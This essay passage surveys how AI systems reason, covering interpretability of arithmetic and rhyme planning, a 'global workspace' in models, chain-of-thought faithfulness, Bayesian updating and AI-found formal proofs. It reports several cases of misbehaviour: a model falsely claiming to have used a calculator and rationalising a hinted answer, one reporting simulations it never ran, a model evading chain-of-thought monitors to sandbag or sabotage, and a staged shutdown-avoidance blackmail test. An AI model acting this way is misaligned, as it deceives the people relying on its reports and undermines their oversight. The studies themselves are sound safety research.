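Addition is a good test because people know several exact methods for it and can recognise them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. They found that the networks had learned to add by rotating around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, the method, whose steps *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out, would work like this:

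1. Turn 8 and 7 into angles at 30° per hour, which gives 240° and 210°. Store each angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. Combine these using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine. The result represents 450°, which is the same direction as 90°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and 90°. The answer 3 is at 90° and scores 1, while 4 is 30° away and scores about 0.87.
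4. Repeat this at other speeds and add up the scores. At 150° per hour, 3 scores 1 again but 4 scores −0.87. The totals are 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour.

Nobody had programmed any trigonometry into the networks. They first memorised the sums in their training data, then gradually built up the general method, and finally lost the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* attributes this to competition between memorisation and the general method. Memorisation needs larger weights with every additional sum, whereas the general method needs weights of the same size however many sums it covers. Training that penalises large weights will eventually favour the method that needs smaller ones.

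Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two that networks have learned for modular addition, the "Clock" and the less familiar "Pizza". It also cites work by Quirke and Barez in which networks doing ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers handled each digit position in a separate stream.

Large language models, which learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, seem to do it less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics". They classified neurons by the patterns each responds to, such as results within a certain range or with certain digits. Each heuristic is compatible with many answers, but a few together can single out one. If one favours results from 90 to 99 and another favours numbers ending in 5, only 95 satisfies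 both.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another worked out the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two paths together gave 95.

Haiku also uses the entry for 6 and 9 when nobody has asked it to add. For example, the entry helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

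When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described a different method, the one taught at school, of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers saw no sign of this method in the graph. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. People's descriptions of their own thinking can be wrong in the same way, so a machine's description of its reasoning as logical is not good evidence that it is.

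### A heuristic can be part of an exact method

Haiku's estimate of the size is a heuristic, because it can be wrong, while the table of last digits is exact. Together they could still guarantee the right answer if the estimate were always less than 5 away from the true sum. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the nearest number with the right last digit would have to be the sum. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 92 gives 95, but an estimate of 89 gives 85.

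This idealised method is therefore an exact algorithm if the error in the estimate always stays small enough, and a heuristic otherwise. For two-digit numbers, someone could check this for all 10,000 pairs. For twenty-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to almost the last digit, so it would no longer save any work. The school method works at any length because each step uses only a pair of digits and a carry.

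A method can be both an algorithm and a heuristic, since an algorithm is a definite series of steps and a heuristic is a method that doesn't guarantee the right answer. The rotating method is exact for its own clock arithmetic but useless for anything else. Haiku's method is rougher, but it is part of a system that can also write poetry.

### Planning a rhyme

The model Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70%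 of cases.

Haiku was working backwards from an intended result, as Logic Theorist did when it looked for an earlier theorem that would prove its goal. Logic Theorist used valid inferences and Haiku used learned associations between sounds, meanings and words, so planning backwards is compatible with either kind of reasoning. Haiku also represented an outcome in order to act towards it, as Bostrom said his military commander must, though Haiku's outcome was only a few words away. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may have improvised, or the tracing may have missed the plan.

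### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a further kind of organisation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the internal pattern that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to write that word immediately or later. At any moment only a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active. They form what the researchers call the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

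The word patterns that rank highest inside a language model often match steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in that order, at successively later layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the pattern for "spider" was active. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

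A single pattern can also serve several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. McCarthy's sentences were useful in the same way, because his program could combine them with any other information it had. However, in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength, and number swaps did especially badly. The model may do some arithmetic outside the workspace, or the method may not pick out the patterns the model uses for small numbers.

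Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model called the language French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the strongest workspace patterns, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

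The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, note in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that activity in the J-space is "spiky". A few patterns are much stronger than the rest, which the two neuroscientists would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols. They want further tests of this parallel. According to the commentary's introduction, Neel Nanda, who worked on the clock-face networks, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

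These results blur Loosemore's distinction between a logic engine made of symbols and a swarm of simple units. Claude is a network of simple units, but some of its patterns behave partly like symbols, in that they stand for recognisable things and the model can reuse them in many operations. However, they do not follow rules that guarantee true conclusions.

### Written reasoning and long puzzles

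Models depend less on this workspace when they can write their steps down. With the workspace patterns removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, can therefore serve as working memory.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple compared models that write long chains of thought with similar models that don't, using puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero, which the researchers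 took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

Alex Lawsen disputed this in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment's main objections are that some solutions were too long for the models to write out, some of the puzzles had no solution, and a solution's length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has a long solution that follows a simple rule. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move.

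The unsolvable puzzles were a plain mistake in the test. The limit on output explains less, because a solution for ten disks has only 1,023 moves and would take about 10,000 tokens at the same rate. A model could fail a puzzle of that size for another reason, even if it knew the right method. Suppose it makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
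|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

A small, steady rate of error can therefore make a score fall to zero, so the fall doesn't show that the model lacks the method. But it does reveal a weakness in how neural networks carry out long deductions, because they may make an error at any step.

The models in Apple's test date from early 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. Many newer systems can also write and run programs. A few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and a computer running them makes practically no mistakes. A model with this ability can solve the puzzle if it recognises that it should use a program and writes a correct one.

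### Bayes' rule, with and without working

Tests of probabilistic inference show how much difference written reasoning and code can make. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first checked whether models' stated probabilities were consistent enough to avoid a Dutch book. For example, a model should not say a film is less likely to score at least 90% with critics than to score at least 95%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of cases for almost every model and type of error. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, Google's smaller open model.

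Filbry and colleagues then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that no model could have memorised the answers. They gave each model the starting probabilities and the chances of every experimental result, and asked it to update its beliefs after each experiment. The results depended on how the model was allowed to work:

- **Without written reasoning.** The models did not follow Bayes' rule. By the end, they gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian did.
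- **With written reasoning.** Recent open models calculated the right probabilities almost exactly on the simpler worlds. They often spent thousands of further tokens checking an answer that was already correct.
- **With code.** In harder worlds, no formula gives the exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and, when it had no way to run code, sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never carried out. When it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

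These models can therefore apply Bayes' rule as an explicit calculation, which is different from reasoning that way by habit. In a third setting, a game of 20 questions about animals, even the best model with written reasoning stayed mostly consistent for only about ten answers.

Two other studies had more favourable results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models trained only to predict text and found that larger and more capable ones updated their beliefs more consistently, much as larger models have more consistent preferences. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models' final beliefs with those implied by their own earlier estimates. For GPT-4o and Claude, the two roughly matched, although the differences were statistically significant. But 75% of GPT-4o's final beliefs and 89% of Claude's were at or above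 95%, so the test provides little information about how they weigh weaker evidence.

Good predictions also do not show how a model makes them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes models trained to behave more like a Bayesian assistant. Researchers could partly read the assistant's changing beliefs from the models' internal activity, but they could not tell whether the models used those beliefs to make their predictions. To find out, they would have to change the beliefs and see whether the predictions changed, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the spider and the ant.

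### Whether a chain of thought can be trusted

A chain of thought is useful evidence about how a model reasons only if the model depends on the steps it describes. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's written steps met this condition on some problems but not others. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched its written ones. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate internally, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. In another version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine, but its written steps looked like a deduction that led to the answer.

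Newer models may make this harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

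OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to hide. Its other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and it has seen no sign of Astra hiding a second meaning in ordinary-looking text. The company therefore thinks Astra may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. That is plausible, because a model that needs its chain of thought as working memory has to write something useful there. This protection would weaken if models could do more reasoning without writing it down.

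Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, networks that pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it consulted were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to extend the technique until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring chains of thought.

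Researchers can sometimes directly examine reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" were active in its workspace before it had written anything. When researchers suppressed such patterns, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which nobody could have learned from the behaviour alone.

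### Extending the findings to a superintelligence

Nanda and colleagues' networks learned an exact method that nobody programmed, so a far more capable network could presumably learn exact methods for harder subjects. But a more capable system need not use more exact methods. Haiku is vastly more capable than those networks but uses a rougher method to add, probably because its training did little to reward perfecting addition over other abilities.

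An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. Much larger systems of the same design would also have this constraint. Opus 4.5 needed about 8% of its depth to get from 21 to 42. A calculation with thousands of dependent steps has to continue outside the network, in written text or in a program. A superintelligence of this kind might recognise patterns and make guesses internally, but leave long deductions to reliable software. Running the layers repeatedly would relax the limit, and a different design might not have it.

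The evidence comes from models well behind the best of late 2026. Haiku was small even by 2024 standards, the workspace experiments mostly used Sonnet 4.5, and Filbry and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models of 2026. The tracing methods also rely on concepts that people can name, and the basic method for reading the J-space finds only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary. If a superintelligence applied strict rules of inference to concepts that have no human name, researchers using these methods might not detect any logic in its reasoning.

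## Mathematics: informal search with formal checking

Mathematics is the fairest test of whether a superhuman reasoner would work by deduction because, unlike doctors and politicians, mathematicians agree on a few axioms, define their terms exactly, and accept a result only when someone has proved it. If deducing from start to finish were the best way to reason, the strongest mathematical systems should be the first to work that way. The systems of 2024 to 2026 do produce deductions, but they find them using heuristics learned in training.

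### A two-line proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people and programs write theorems with their proofs, and a program then checks every step. This is a complete example:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states the theorem. P and Q are any two statements, such as "the car is at home" and "the tank is full". The symbol ∧ means "and", and h is an assumed proof of "P and Q". The claim after the last colon is "Q and P".

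The second line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of an "and" statement is a pair containing a proof of the left half and a proof of the right half, in that order. So h.1 proves P and h.2 proves Q, and the second line swaps them. Lean checks that the first member of the new pair proves Q and that the second proves P. If someone wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, Lean would reject the proof even if the car was at home and the tank was full, because the first member would prove P instead of Q.

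People usually write long formal proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split the goal in two". Each tactic runs a small program that builds part of the proof. A tactic may contain a mistake, but a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. The kernel can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

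### AlphaProof's training and its silver medal

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that adapts AlphaZero's method to the proof assistant Lean. AlphaProof's network takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests proof steps, called tactics, and estimates how many more the proof will need, much as AlphaZero's network suggests chess moves and estimates who will win. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 8 more tactics, the system counts only the longer part, 8, instead of the total, 11, which favors splits into parts of similar difficulty.

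The training went like this:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a problem that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.
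3. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of these statements.
4. Lean checked what it found. Training then made the successful tactics more likely and the estimates more accurate, and the system returned to step 3.

The repeated part of AlphaProof's training took about 80,000 chip-days. By the end, the network could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with a short search. Early versions could not match that even with far more search. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof could also generate easier or more general variants and train on those.

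At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated five of the six problems into Lean by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all functions with a certain property. For these, a language model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, taking two to three days on each, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, which earned a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

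AlphaProof closely resembles Logic Theorist because both build proofs by applying rules of inference. Lean only checks whether a tactic is legal, so AlphaProof relies on learned heuristics to choose among the legal ones.

### Proofs in ordinary language

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a language model that read the Olympiad problems in English and wrote its proofs in English, without using Lean.

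| System | Language of the proofs | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Formal | 28/42 | 2–3 days for each of AlphaProof's solutions |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 | English | 35/42 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Google DeepMind's model, 2025 | English | 35/42 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |

Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Each model solved the first five problems but not the sixth. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth, which its developers described to Scientific American as progress against models making up answers.

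The comparison with AlphaProof is not entirely fair, because the problems were different, the models were a year newer, and the companies did not publish how much computation they used. Systems that work in Lean also improved. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems by combining a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning. Two other Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Systems can do very well with or without Lean, but neither kind finds its proofs by deduction alone.

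### Finding a proof and certifying it

Finding a proof means choosing a few useful steps from an enormous number of possible ones, whereas certifying it means checking the chosen steps. A search method can be wrong nearly all the time and still be useful if a reliable checker rejects its mistakes.

Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a theorem once in every 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts it will produce about 5 correct proofs and 4,995 wrong ones, with a 99% chance of at least one correct proof. If Lean checks the attempts, only the correct ones pass. If a human referee checks them instead, and accepts every correct proof but also 1% of the wrong ones, she will pass about 5 correct proofs and 50 wrong ones. A proof she accepts then has only a 9% chance of being correct.

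Formal checking doesn't help, though, if the model almost never finds a correct proof. If the model were right once in a trillion attempts, it would probably never produce a proof that Lean would accept, which is why AlphaProof's training mattered so much.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a large collection of unsolved problems, which AI companies have often used as a test. An OpenAI manager made the first big claim in October 2025, mistakenly announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that were unknown to the person who runs a website about the problems.

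Aristotle and AxiomProver each produced Lean versions of solutions to open Erdős problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem to be resolved by a language model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180. OpenAI said the model had generated the arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

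On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion can break down after starting from a smooth flow, and OpenAI's answer is that they can. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

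OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, which form 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The model therefore failed on most of the problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

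Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some only slightly. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

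In another claim, on 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This bears on the earlier argument that hard problems force a machine to use heuristics. The hypothesis holds, roughly, that every exact method for a standard form of the satisfiability problem takes exponentially longer in the worst case as formulas get longer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could begin to study it. Even if the disproof is correct, it need not provide an efficient method. If a method took 2 to the power √n steps for a formula with n letters, its running time would grow more slowly than exponentially, but it would still need about 10³⁰ steps for a formula with 10,000 letters.

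### Seventeen million lines

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, while Claude supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

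Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any such proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them, and the Lean community answered them within a day:

- **Does the formal statement match the real problem?** Alpöge's code proves the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Two comparison tools confirmed that nobody had altered it.
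- **Does the code compile?** Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of its modules without errors.
- **Does it prove the stated theorem?** He also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption added.
- **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them have formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

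Sutherland's figures come from unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), which also reports that the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The proof is therefore about as certain as a proof can be, although nobody can yet explain it. Lean's certificate doesn't provide an explanation, which mathematicians also want because the ideas in a proof often help with other problems.

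Outsiders checked the other large results less completely. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations, but it depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Outsiders had examined OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof and found a different kind of problem.

### What a formal check leaves open

If a proof assistant accepts a theorem, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, but people may still misread it. For instance, Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. The proof is valid, but anyone who took the minus sign in its usual sense would believe something false.

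OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, led to a dispute of this kind. The Clay problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as exact mathematics and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and said they were satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

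Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disagreed in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He pointed out that the official description of the problem excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a series of approximations has some limit but not that the limit has the required properties. Similarly, any endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that settles towards some limit, but knowing this isn't enough to work out whether the limit is 0 or 0.5. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, called the result a "very important milestone". This is compatible with Woit's objection, since a proof can be important without answering the Clay Institute's question. More checking in Lean can't settle the matter, because the disagreement is about which statement to prove.

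The proof that the checker accepts may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

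Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version needs five because it proves the estimate differently. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the paper still needs referees.

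Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But that result covers every possible text, and people usually need to compare only one statement. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short, and other people had written it in advance, so a reader could check it without reading most of the 17 million lines.

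### Whether a superintelligence would need the check

A superintelligence might make so few mistakes that it could do without Lean, and for short proofs it probably could. Good mathematicians already publish sound proofs that no computer has checked, and the English-language proofs at the 2025 Olympiad were also correct.

Long proofs require a much lower error rate. If each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof were one step, a reasoner would need to make fewer than about one error in 1.7 billion steps to have a 99% chance of getting every line right. A superintelligence might achieve that, but running a checker would be far easier, and it could build one into itself. It would then need no outside help, but it would still use one process to find proofs and another to certify them. People would want the certificate anyway, because they could not judge such a proof by reading it. The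 same applies to a machine that requires proof before modifying itself, except that it would also need true premises about the physical world.

The sign error in October shows that, at present levels of capability, even a very strong model's work needs checking. According to Infobae, the manuscripts came from the same model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier.

### Medicine and politics

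Learned heuristics can search for answers in any subject, but a complete formal check requires agreed premises and an exact definition of success. Only parts of medical reasoning meet those conditions. If a guideline recommends 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and a child weighs 20 kilograms, a program can certify that the dose is 300 milligrams, but not that the guideline suits this child or that the nurse typed the weight correctly.

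A clinical trial tests the treatment itself, but it takes years and gives a statistical answer. AlphaProof could learn from attempts at 80 million statements because Lean could check each attempt quickly. A company that ran 100 trials a year would need 800,000 years to test as many treatments. The company could instead ask a second AI system to review proposed treatments. Informal review can be useful. When a mathematician posted a human-written 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, readers using AI models reported problems within hours. But an AI reviewer can miss errors, as a tired referee can, and it may have learned the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

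Physics has the same difficulty, although it uses a lot of mathematics. In a comment under *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit wrote that mathematicians can tell from a Lean proof of something new and important that an AI-generated paper contains something worthwhile. He sees no such sign for speculative papers in theoretical physics, and thinks language models are extremely good at producing work that only looks valuable.

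Formal checking is even harder to apply to politics. A program can check that a city's budget adds up or that two clauses of a law don't contradict each other, but it can't prove that closing a road to cars will make the city better. Residents disagree about what "better" means, and the city can't test the road both open and closed under the same conditions.

These limits on checking don't determine how good a system's guesses will be. Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability extends little beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A system might also plan weddings well and give good political advice without anyone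 being able to certify either. People would then have to judge it by its record, which takes longer to build and is easier to misread than the result of a Lean check.
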